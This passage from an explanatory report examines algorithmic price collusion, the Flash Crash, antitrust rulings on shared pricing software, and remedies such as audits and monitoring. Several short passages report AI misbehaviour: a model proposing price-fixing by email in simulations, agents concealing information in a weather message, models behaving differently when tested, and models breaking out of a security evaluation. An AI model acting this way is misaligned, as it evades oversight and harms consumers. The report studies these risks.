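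3. With few other buyers, these traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
4. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although much of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.
5. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

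The trouble also spread to individual shares. Many automated traders paused when prices moved sharply, and some of the remaining orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

A volume target is risky because the program's own sales can raise the volume it responds to. Suppose other investors trade a steady number of contracts per minute, and fast traders resell each contract from the program $k$ times within the minute. Each contract the program sells then adds $1+k$ to the volume, which leads it to sell another $0.09(1+k)$ contracts in the next minute. With $k=5$, the program settles at about twice its selling rate without reselling. If $k$ exceeds about 10, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale in the next minute, so sales grow every minute until the program runs out of contracts or something interrupts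 it.

A 2017 study by Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders amplified the crash as other buyers disappeared, but did not trigger it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites this study and also covers research from ordinary conditions, in which fast traders tend to trade against temporary pricing errors and algorithmic trading has made it cheaper to buy and sell. Fast traders can therefore steady a market in normal times but worsen a severe fall if they try to reduce their holdings together.

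The cause of the crash is harder to establish than the sequence of trades. By design, the selling program accounted for only about 9 per cent of volume, so other sellers mattered too, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The speed of the recovery suggests that new information about companies was not the main cause. The five-second pause is only weak evidence that such safeguards work, since buyers might have returned at that moment anyway.

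### Which of these systems learned

The best-documented cases involve software that follows fixed rules, and the least is known about the systems most likely to have learned their behavior.

| System | What is known about how it worked | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol software | Suppliers advertise machine learning; the programs in use are unknown | Possibly |
| AI pricing at Swedish stations | A handful of stations, with frequent price changes | Possibly |
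| Amazon repricing software | Undercuts to a minimum and may then reset | No; people chose the rules |
| Fast online retailers | Respond automatically to rivals; code unknown | Not established |
| Rental software | Recommends rents, allegedly using rivals' private data | Not established |
| Sellers of the $23 million book | Fixed multiples of each other's prices | No |
| Flash Crash selling program | Fixed share of recent volume | No |
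| High-frequency traders in the crash | Trades are known; code is mostly secret | Not established |

The German study is therefore the main field evidence that learning agents may have raised prices. The most detailed description of a petrol-pricing program comes from a Danish company, a2i Systems, and may not apply to the German stations. The company's software uses a neural network to predict results from a station's own prices and sales, its rivals' prices, and conditions such as traffic. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that the software was available in Germany, and Harrington writes that stations there adopted it widely. But the company told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

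The description also leaves open whether such software could learn to collude. It doesn't mention deliberate price experiments or specify whether the program maximises immediate or longer-term profit. A program that learned only from past results and chose the price that maximised immediate profit would tend towards competitive prices, as in Nisan and Zerah's theorem.

Assad and colleagues treat the one-year delay as evidence of learning, because Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners also took a long time to reach high prices. The comparison is loose because a station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes in a year, whereas the Q-learners typically needed 850,000 periods. The petrol software could still have learned to set high prices within a year if it trained on past data, learned more efficiently, or counted every few minutes as a new decision even when it left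 the price alone. Or station managers could have discovered during that year that their neighbour now matched every price cut, and raised their programs' minimum prices in response. Price data alone isn't enough to tell whether the program or the managers learned, but a log of the software's settings could show this.

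## Competition law and financial regulation

Most competition law targets agreements, and a high price without one is generally lawful. Courts therefore usually care more about whether anyone agreed to keep prices high than about whether a program or its manager learned to do so.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as requiring an agreement between independent parties. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a commitment to a common scheme in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices. The parties need not have put the agreement into words, and a plaintiff can prove it with circumstantial evidence. But what economists call tacit collusion is not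 enough on its own to count as an agreement.

Article 101 of the EU treaty and the UK's Chapter I prohibition also cover concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. Since the 1970s, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a firm may still adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or are likely to do.

One reason for this tolerance is that retaliation can look like competition. When Calvano and colleagues forced a Q-learning seller to cut its price to 1.58, its rival responded with an average price of 1.54. A rival maximizing only that period's profit would have charged about 1.52, according to the logit formula. A ban on responding to price cuts would therefore also ban competition, and a court could hardly order a firm to set prices as though it had no rivals.

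The legal gap predates pricing software. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who argued in 1941 that firms learning from experience would eventually act as though they had combined.

Because similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, American plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence must also show "plus factors". The three main kinds listed by the Third Circuit are a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. In a market with few sellers, the first two may show only that the sellers watch each other. If rivals agreed on prices, the agreement is illegal "per se", so the plaintiff does not have to prove that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other restraints by the rule of reason, weighing harm against benefits.

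### Three types of conduct

**People use software to carry out an agreement.** The Topkins case is an example. The CMA describes a similar British case from 2016, in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep the agreement. American, EU and British law all prohibit this.

When rivals share one pricing tool, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, in which the supplier is the hub, its clients are the spokes, and an agreement among the clients is the rim. Without that agreement, each client may simply have bought advice. Hovenkamp would find a price-fixing conspiracy if each client had promised the supplier to charge the recommended price, even if the clients never spoke to each other. The Third Circuit requires an agreement among the clients, although a court can infer one from their conduct.

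**Separate agents learn to coordinate.** The CMA, following the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, distinguishes predictable agents from autonomous ones. A predictable agent reacts in a known way, for example by following a price leader and punishing price cuts. An autonomous agent has only a goal, such as maximising profit, and may learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. Musolff's resetting sellers are close to predictable agents, and Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners are autonomous. According to the CMA, the Chapter I prohibition covers predictable agents only if their use amounts to an agreement or concerted practice.

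Language models that can send messages do not fit neatly into these types. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing to its rivals by email. Such emails from employees would be strong evidence of an agreement. Hovenkamp says liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do, which might protect a firm that knew nothing of its program's emails. But firms are often liable for what employees do without permission, and courts could treat programs the same way. Programs may also hide such messages. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents that had been told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather.

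### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two American appeals courts have considered cases about Cendyn software that recommends room rates to casino hotels. Guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) and hotels in Atlantic City in *Cornish-Adebiyi*. Both courts decided only whether the guests' claims, if true, were enough for the case to continue, not whether the hotels had fixed prices.

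| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained trade | The hotels agreed with each other to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Hotels' confidential data | No claim that Cendyn pooled it | Cendyn allegedly used it to advise competing hotels |
| Recommendations accepted | Allegedly 90% | Allegedly 90% |
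| Decision | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | Case revived, July 2026 |

The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves, but dropped that claim on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore assumed that each hotel had bought the software independently. It found that the licences required the hotels to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but did not limit how the hotels competed for guests. The judges gave the example of a market research firm. If several hotels learn from it that guests like to sleep late, they may all charge for late check-out, but each still wants to win the others' customers.

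The guests had relied on a 1960 case in which car dealers broke the law by using a common price list as a starting point for sales, even though none of them had to follow it. The Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because the dealers had agreed with each other to use the list. The federal antitrust agencies had argued more broadly that contracting with a common software provider could amount to accepting an invitation to act together, even without a direct agreement among competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025).

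The Ninth Circuit also said that its analysis might change if a supplier shared hotels' confidential information, and that the freedom to reject recommendations would not protect hotels that had agreed to follow them. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. These limits weaken the American Antitrust Institute's objection, in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

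The Atlantic City guests did pursue the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They alleged that Cendyn combined the hotels' current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to recommend rates, which it uploaded automatically. They also alleged that staff needed special permission to override a rate, that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so, and that a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The Third Circuit held that these and other allegations made an agreement plausible.

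The judges adopted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and tell all the firms what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. An industry-funded research group had asked whether petrol stations that used the same spreadsheet formulas would also be conspirators. The court replied that the hotels were accused of much more, including pooling confidential information and relying on each other not to undercut the resulting rates.

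The two rulings are largely compatible. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes them as reaching opposite conclusions, but it also identifies pooled data as a significant difference. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* notes that only the Third Circuit directly decided what a hub-and-spoke claim of this kind must allege.

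The Third and Ninth Circuits interpret some similar facts differently. The Third Circuit thought a 90 per cent acceptance rate for recommendations supported an inference of agreement, while the Ninth suggested a hotel might accept them because it trusted them or found them convenient. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill rooms because their guests also gamble. Yet in Atlantic City room rates rose while occupancy fell, and the Third Circuit could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

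High room rates can have explanations other than an agreement. The Las Vegas guests argued that the software led hotels to pursue profit instead of high occupancy, but the Ninth Circuit considered that ordinary business. The sellers in Asker and colleagues' study also charged high prices without an agreement, because they had stopped testing price cuts. According to the Atlantic City complaint, the hotels charged 25 per cent more per room in 2022 than in 2019, but general inflation accounts for roughly 14 percentage points of that. The alleged data pooling is stronger evidence of an agreement than the rates are, and the Atlantic City guests must now prove that the pooling happened.

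Trial courts have also looked for more than shared data. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes a case about mobile home rents that failed because the supplier did not recommend prices, although it distributed confidential data. In a case about payments to doctors that survived, the platform both recommended rates and allegedly let insurers exchange sensitive information.

### RealPage, Willow Bridge and the new state laws

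In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, the rental software company. The settlement was a consent decree, which is a court order whose terms both sides accept. Such an order binds the parties but does not establish what the law requires of anyone else.

According to Morrison Foerster, the proposed decree would bar RealPage from using competitors' non-public data to set rents and restrict training on lease data less than 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that encouraged landlords to accept recommendations or that favoured increases over reductions. The terms would still let a program learn from publicly advertised rents, so they would not stop separate programs from learning to follow each other's rents.

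The department also proposed settlements with several landlords in 2025. One of them, LivCor, agreed not to use algorithms that draw on competitors' non-public data, and not to let algorithms use its own data to advise competitors.

In July 2026, the department negotiated a further decree with Willow Bridge, a property manager. Hovenkamp quotes its statement that Willow Bridge and other landlords had shared data through RealPage and had also discussed rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings with one another. He says the decree goes beyond price fixing because it also restricts the exchange of pricing information between landlords who could discuss prices. Changes to RealPage's software could not have prevented landlords from communicating directly. Because they did so, the case is a poor precedent for agents that learn without human contact.

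State legislatures have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use, drawing on competitors' data, to influence prices. Morrison Foerster notes that the definition covers public as well as private data, and that plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action.

The firm says the law "expressly outlaws" using or distributing such algorithms, but the clause Hovenkamp quotes is narrower and applies if someone coerces another person to adopt a recommended price. Hovenkamp thinks the law would have changed the result in *Gibson*, which is doubtful because the Las Vegas hotels were free to reject recommendations, so the guests would still have had to show coercion or a conspiracy. He also reports that the law is already being used against software that recommends petrol prices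 and can send them directly to pumps.

Under the Californian definition, two petrol stations running copies of the same program could be using a common algorithm even if each copy learned only from posted prices. Stations running programs from different suppliers probably would not be, even if the programs behaved identically.

New York now bars landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, whether or not that information is public. RealPage has challenged the law on free speech and due process grounds. Connecticut's law on rental software exempts publicly available competitor data, so it would not apply to a program that uses only advertised rents.

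### Collective dominance and market investigations in Europe

European law can also reach coordination without an agreement. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and several independent firms may hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published on 3 September, set out four factors for establishing collective dominance based on tacit coordination:

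1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate.
2. Each can tell whether the others are keeping to it.
3. A firm that departs from it faces a credible and timely response.
4. Competitors and customers cannot undermine the result.

These factors closely match the theory of repeated pricing. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone retaliated or threatened to, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be enough to deter a price cut.

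The guidelines say that AI and algorithms may make rivals easier to monitor, and that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may help dissimilar firms coordinate. A footnote suggests that the spread of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Experiments with separate agents give little support for the idea that algorithms overcome differences between firms. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when sellers had different goals or information, and Luo and colleagues found that collusion broke down when costs differed. But a common supplier could tailor its recommendations to each client, so the Commission's claim is more plausible for shared tools.

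Some high prices would not meet the third condition. If sellers charge high prices only because they have never properly tested lower ones, a firm that undercut its rivals would face no retaliation. An authority would therefore need to know why prices were high as well as how high they were.

An authority that proves collective dominance must also prove abuse, because dominance itself is lawful. The guidelines cover conduct that excludes competitors, whereas overcharging customers is a separate, exploitative abuse. The Commission says its principles for assessing dominance also apply to excessive prices, but the guidelines contain no method for deciding when a price is excessive. However, an authority does not have to prove that the firms intended to distort competition, which removes one difficulty with learned behaviour.

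The Commission acknowledges that it has seldom used Article 102 against tacit coordination. Marinova's *Collective Dominance Under Scrutiny* (2025) criticised the draft guidelines for lacking clear standards of evidence for judging past conduct. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* notes that the final version expands the chapter on collective dominance. An authority applying the four conditions must still distinguish coordination from independent adaptation, which is hard.

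French regulators have treated the risk as less immediate. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* examines AI agents, including those that may soon shop on consumers' behalf. Automated shopping was not yet available in France at the time. Its summary mentions algorithmic collusion as a risk, but none of the opinion's six recommendations deals with it directly. They cover matters such as access to distribution channels, data portability and open technical standards. The Autorité wants regulators to use existing rules fully and try guidance before legislation, and would prefer any new law to be made at EU level.

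In the UK, the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing whether firms reached a common understanding. Market investigations could apply to separate learning agents more directly than Article 102, because the CMA would not have to show that the firms were dominant or had abused their position. An investigation leads to remedies for the market rather than a finding that a firm broke the law.

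Under the CMA's March 2026 guidance, a firm using a shared tool may be breaking the law if it could reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody told it this. The tool's supplier may be liable too. The CMA now offers leniency for exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

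| Law | Software carries out an agreement | Rivals share a tool | Separate agents learn to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Prohibited | Prohibited if the rivals agreed to set prices through it | Generally lawful |
| EU Article 101, UK Chapter I | Prohibited | Can be prohibited if confidential information passes through it | Generally lawful |
| California's AB 325 | Covered if the firms use a common algorithm | Prohibited in a conspiracy or if someone coerces adoption | Mostly outside its reach |
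| EU Article 102 | Applies if there is dominance and abuse | Applies if there is dominance and abuse | Applies if there is dominance and abuse |
| UK market investigation | Remedies possible | Remedies possible | Remedies possible without proof of agreement |

### Intent and market manipulation

In financial markets, any large trade can move a price, so manipulation laws often use the trader's intent to separate illegal trading from ordinary trading. The US Securities Exchange Act, for example, prohibits a series of trades that raise or lower a share's price if the purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Spoofing, also an offence in the US, is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it.

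Software can provide evidence of a person's intent. In 2015, an American jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to place large orders as decoys. A learned strategy may leave no such evidence, because nobody had to request or describe it.

Dou and colleagues' planning agents bought together to attract trend-following investors and then sold to them at inflated prices. A person who did this on purpose could face a manipulation charge. A firm that had set its program only to maximise profit could argue that it never intended to mislead anyone. That defence would be weaker if the firm noticed the pattern and left the program running.

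The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent, although criminal liability generally still requires it. A trade can count as manipulation if it gives a misleading signal about an asset or fixes its price at an artificial level. This makes it easier for regulators to act against a learned strategy, but they must still distinguish an artificial price from one that reflects real demand.

Some of the simulated harms fall outside both competition and manipulation law. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, the simpler speculators gained by trading less, without agreeing to do so or sending a false signal. Investors who leave a sound fund because of past bad luck do nothing illegal either. Prosecution offers little protection against such behaviour, so regulators would have to change how the market works.

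In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI trading programs might learn to profit from periods of market stress and act to make them more likely. It added that the programs could facilitate collusion or manipulation without their managers' knowledge. In 2023, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that if many firms relied on the same models or data, they could react alike and cause a crisis. Neither the committee nor Gensler said that learning agents had already caused one.

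### Segmented markets and simpler rules

Brunnermeier proposes more radical changes for his scenario in which AI agents understand people much better than people understand them. He would separate financial markets into segments so that people could still trade in some of them if AI-dominated markets became impossible to interpret. He considers circuit breakers, which pause trading, and kill switches, which turn programs off, partly an illusion. If programs are also the main buyers, using a kill switch during a crash removes the buyers along with the sellers.

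Separate markets for humans and AI programs could spread buyers and sellers more thinly and lose some of the cheaper trading that fast programs provide in normal times. The separation would also be incomplete, because people in the human-only market could watch prices in the AI market or ask a program what to do. The human-only market might still be a useful fallback if people could keep trading there when the AI market failed.

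Brunnermeier also favours strict, simple rules over finely tuned ones. A detailed rule gives a learning agent more opportunities to find profitable behaviour just inside the rule's limits. Central banks are sometimes vague about when they will intervene so that traders can't anticipate it, but an agent that predicts people well might still do so. Brunnermeier argues that only genuine randomness would remain unpredictable.

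Brunnermeier doubts that testing programs before deployment can replace these safeguards. A trading program trained during decades of falling interest rates might learn to always hold long-term bonds, and would look successful until rates rose. More advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. He also cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

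These examples justify caution about relying on tests alone, but they do not show that people and AI need separate markets. Brunnermeier presents his proposals as preparation for an adverse scenario and expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks. If that scenario never arrived, simpler rules and stress tests that include AI traders would be easier to reverse than splitting the financial system.

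### Liability without an agreement

Harrington would extend competition law to separate learning agents. He argues that courts look for communication partly because they cannot observe the strategy in a manager's head. An investigator can examine a program's strategy by reading its code or feeding it different price histories. He would therefore prohibit pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices, even if the firms never communicated.

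This partly answers the objection that retaliation looks like competition. In Calvano and colleagues' test, the rival responded to a price cut by charging 1.54, which was close to an ordinary competitive reply. But before the cut, the rival had kept its price at 1.78, although charging about 1.61 would have earned it more in that period. After the price war, it returned to a high price. An investigator with access to the program could check whether expected retaliation explained both choices, which would be much harder with a human manager.

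Dou, Goldstein and Ji raise a similar concern about trading. If enforcement depends on evidence of communication or shared intent, it will miss programs that separately learn to restrain their trading. A ban on retaliation would cover only the programs in their low-noise markets, because those in the high-noise markets did not rely on retaliation.

The same limitation applies to prices. A rule aimed at retaliation would miss Brown and MacKay's fast seller, which raises prices just by responding in its own short-term interest. It could also catch programs that respond sharply to any unexpected price but did not learn to do so to deter price cuts. Language models add another difficulty because a few words in a prompt can change how they set prices.

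Those who favor waiting can also point to how little evidence there is from real markets. The CMA says researchers have reached no overall consensus, and the German petrol study remains the main field evidence about programs that may have learned. Pricing software can also help consumers. Musolff found that Amazon sellers who adopted it initially cut their prices. The Third Circuit cites research by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker showing that better demand forecasts can make undercutting more tempting. Broad liability might discourage these uses along with the harmful ones.

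Firms keep their software confidential, so waiting will not by itself produce better evidence. Market investigations let regulators obtain the missing records and change harmful practices without first deciding that a firm deserves punishment.

The case for fining a firm is weakest when its program learned to retaliate against price cuts without the firm's knowledge and no reliable test could have revealed it. The case is stronger when the firm knows about the retaliation and keeps using the program because the resulting prices are profitable. Fining only firms that knew would leave some harm unpunished, and it might tempt firms not to check how their programs behave. Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring firms to keep records and test their programs, if the tests can detect retaliation reliably.

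## Tests of remedies: audits, market rules and algorithm design

A duty to test pricing programs helps only if the test can tell competitive programs from collusive ones. Researchers have proposed such tests, and have also tried to prevent collusion by changing how programs learn, how markets work and what happens to sellers that collude. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. The main exception is evidence from Germany, where a rule on petrol pricing appears to have raised prices.

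### Auditing a seller's prices

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that requires a seller's pricing data but not its code. A seller passes if its swap regret is low, meaning it could not have earned much more by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. For each period, the auditor needs the price, the sales, and the probability with which the seller's pricing program chose each possible price.

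The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. This is possible if the program picks its prices partly at random. With $q_t$ for sales in period $t$ and $\pi_t(p)$ for the probability of choosing price $p$, estimated average sales at that price are

$$\hat q(p)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\frac{q_t}{\pi_t(p)}$$

Suppose one buyer arrives per period in the logit market. A seller charges 1.93 with probability 0.9 and 1.66 with probability 0.1, while its rival stays at 1.93. Over 1,000 periods, the seller charges 1.66 about 100 times and makes about 62 sales at that price. Dividing 62 by 0.1 gives 620, the estimated number of sales if it had charged 1.66 throughout. With a cost of 1 per unit, the seller would have earned 0.412 per period at 1.66, compared with 0.337 at 1.93. It therefore earned 0.075 less in the nine periods out of ten when it charged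 1.93, so its regret is about 0.067 per period.

This calculation takes the rival's prices as given. A seller that keeps its price at 1.93 for fear of a price war has as much regret as one that never tested a cut, so the auditor does not have to determine why the seller kept its price there. But the audit in effect requires firms to ignore how rivals will react. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1988 opinion in which Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order this. Some sellers would also fail the audit without colluding. Brown and MacKay's slow seller, which charges 1.64 because a faster rival will follow any cut, has a regret of about 0.016.

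The auditor rarely knows the seller's cost, so it uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look most competitive. The table shows how this could help two colluding sellers whose true cost is 1.

| Price both sellers charge | Regret at the true cost | Cost that would make this price competitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.70 | 0.017 | 1.26 |
| 1.93 | 0.075 | 1.53 |

If the auditor accepts costs of up to 1.30, the sellers can safely charge 1.70 and keep 71 per cent of the gains from collusion. Sophisticated colluders would choose the highest price that a believable cost could justify. They could also ignore information that would otherwise lead them to lower their prices.

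Programs may pass an audit in this way without anyone planning it. In simulations for *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The low-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a regret threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. Investigators could narrow the range of plausible costs by studying the industry, and regulators could require outside suppliers' programs to log the costs clients enter.

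The original audit also required programs to try every possible price. The refined version drops this requirement, but missing evidence counts against the seller. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes sales as high as at the nearest lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that everyone would have bought.

Small overcharges are hard to detect. Suppose a program has 15 possible prices of up to 2.00 and tries each at least 1 per cent of the time, which commits 15 per cent of its periods to experiments. Under the worst-case formula, detecting the regret of 0.017 in the table with 95 per cent confidence would take over two trillion periods. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since a million periods gave useful estimates in the simulations.

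An auditor with access to the programs could examine their strategies directly. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) query programs that have stopped learning and map their responses. Each point on the map is a combination of prices, with an arrow to the combination the programs would set next. Among Q-learners, the collusion index correlated strongly with the number of routes through the busiest point and the number of arrows leading into the prices where the programs settle. The map for the standard logit market has only 225 points, but a language model that rereads 100 periods of prices and its own notes has far too many possible situations to map this way.

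### Training sellers not to punish

Sivachandran and Paleja designed their method, CURB, to stop Q-learning sellers from learning to collude in the first place. During training, a seller's reward is its profit minus a penalty:

$$\text{reward}=\pi-\lambda D$$

Here $D$ measures how differently the seller prices after a rival's price cut than at other times. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each price. If a seller normally charges 1.93 in 90 per cent of periods and 1.47 in the rest, but charges 1.93 in only 20 per cent after a cut, $D$ is 0.7. With $\lambda=0.2$, the penalty is 0.14 per period, more than the 0.115 a seller gains from monopoly pricing.

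Two sellers that never punish might both keep charging 1.93 simply because they already do. CURB therefore also gives each program fictional experiences in which it undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

In the two-seller logit market, average prices fell from about 1.82 to 1.47, and the collusion index fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The method's penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and its fictional experiences alone had little effect. A penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ changed little, and markets with three sellers needed $\lambda=0.5$. CURB also reduced collusion among neural-network learners and among sellers that set quantities.

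Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two sellers, a large enough penalty rules out equilibria that depend on punishment. The proof requires $\lambda$ to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest profit in a single period, which is at least 0.29 in the logit market, so it does not cover the experimental result at $\lambda = 0.2$.

Firms would have little reason to adopt CURB voluntarily, since the sellers in the experiment lost about 31 per cent of their profit. The fictional experiences also require a formula for demand, which real sellers rarely have. The penalty applies to any change in pricing after a rival's cut, including an ordinary competitive reply. This does little harm where demand and costs never change, but elsewhere it could make sellers slower to adjust to new conditions.

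### Prohibition and enforcement for language models

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling language models not to collude prevents collusion. In their simulated market, two firms choose how much of each of two products to make. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ran the firms, in six combinations. Firms in this market typically collude through market division, with each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

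The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, firms had no governance. In the second, their prompts banned collusion. In the third, a monitoring program compared public market data with fixed thresholds. Firms that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Each round, they also read a notice of their current status and how to restore it.

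| | No governance | Ban in the prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six combinations.

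Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives. A firm has reason to comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty at least equals the gain from colluding. If collusion adds 100 to profit per round and the monitor catches half of it, the penalty must be at least 200.

The threat alone did not secure compliance. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took some enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms also received new notices every round, whereas the written ban never changed, so the main comparison does not separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

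The monitor looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers' grades depended on the same two features. Firms could avoid both and still raise prices by cutting output equally in each product instead of dividing the market. The monitor also flagged firms whose output stayed unusually similar, which might catch this, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. The fall in profit does not prove that firms colluded less, because part of it came from the fines.

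### Steering buyers to the cheaper seller

An online platform can make undercutting more rewarding by showing the cheaper product more prominently. Suppose a platform showed buyers in the logit market only the cheaper of the two products, choosing at random if prices were equal. The sellers' best joint price would be about 1.80, and each would earn 0.276 on average at that price. A seller that slightly undercut it would double its profit for that period.

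But steering also makes retaliation harsher, because a price war would then push prices down to cost and eliminate all profit. The critical discount factor would rise only from 0.39 to 0.50, still far below 0.95. A platform could weaken retaliation by also considering past prices, for example by letting a seller that cut its price keep the prominent position for a while after its rival responds.

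Sivachandran and Paleja tested versions of two such rules, which they credit to Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023). They trained Q-learning sellers under each rule, then measured prices with the rule removed. After training with a rule based only on current prices, the sellers charged 1.45 and 1.72 on average, and the collusion index was 0.07. With a rule that also used past prices, they charged 1.52 and 1.57, and the index was 0.04. These figures reflect what the sellers had learned and don't measure what buyers would pay while a platform was steering them.

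Hiding a product also hurts buyers who would have preferred it. Under the logit formula, buyers who face two products priced at 1.93 would be better off with only one if its price fell below about 1.75. Sellers may also adapt to the rule. Amazon usually gives its main purchase button to the cheapest seller, yet Musolff found that price-resetting software raised prices on Amazon.

### Limits on raising prices

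Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. The rule is modelled on Austria's, which has limited price increases since 2009, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026). The Austrian evidence is mixed. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) cites studies that found benefits, others that found higher profit margins, and a recent one that found no significant effect on prices.

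Early estimates of the German rule's effects are unfavourable. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule raised average petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents per litre, a large increase on the 2016 to 2018 average of about 8 cents. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* finds that petrol prices rose by nearly 5 cents. Neither study finds a clear effect on diesel. Both had to separate the rule's effect from turmoil in oil markets caused by the Iran war.

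The rule may raise margins because all stations can raise their prices together at noon, so none has to lead a price rise alone. A station also has reason to set a high price at noon, since it can cut the price later but cannot reverse a cut until the next day. The rule does not weaken retaliation, because rivals can respond to any price cut immediately.

Drivers may have lost less than these estimates suggest. *Economists slam German petrol price law for pushing up prices* (2026) reports the economy ministry's objection that the margin study lacked data on how much fuel people bought at each time of day. Drivers could save a lot by buying when prices were lowest. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the motoring association ADAC found a record average gap of 14.6 cents between the day's highest and lowest prices for E10 petrol.

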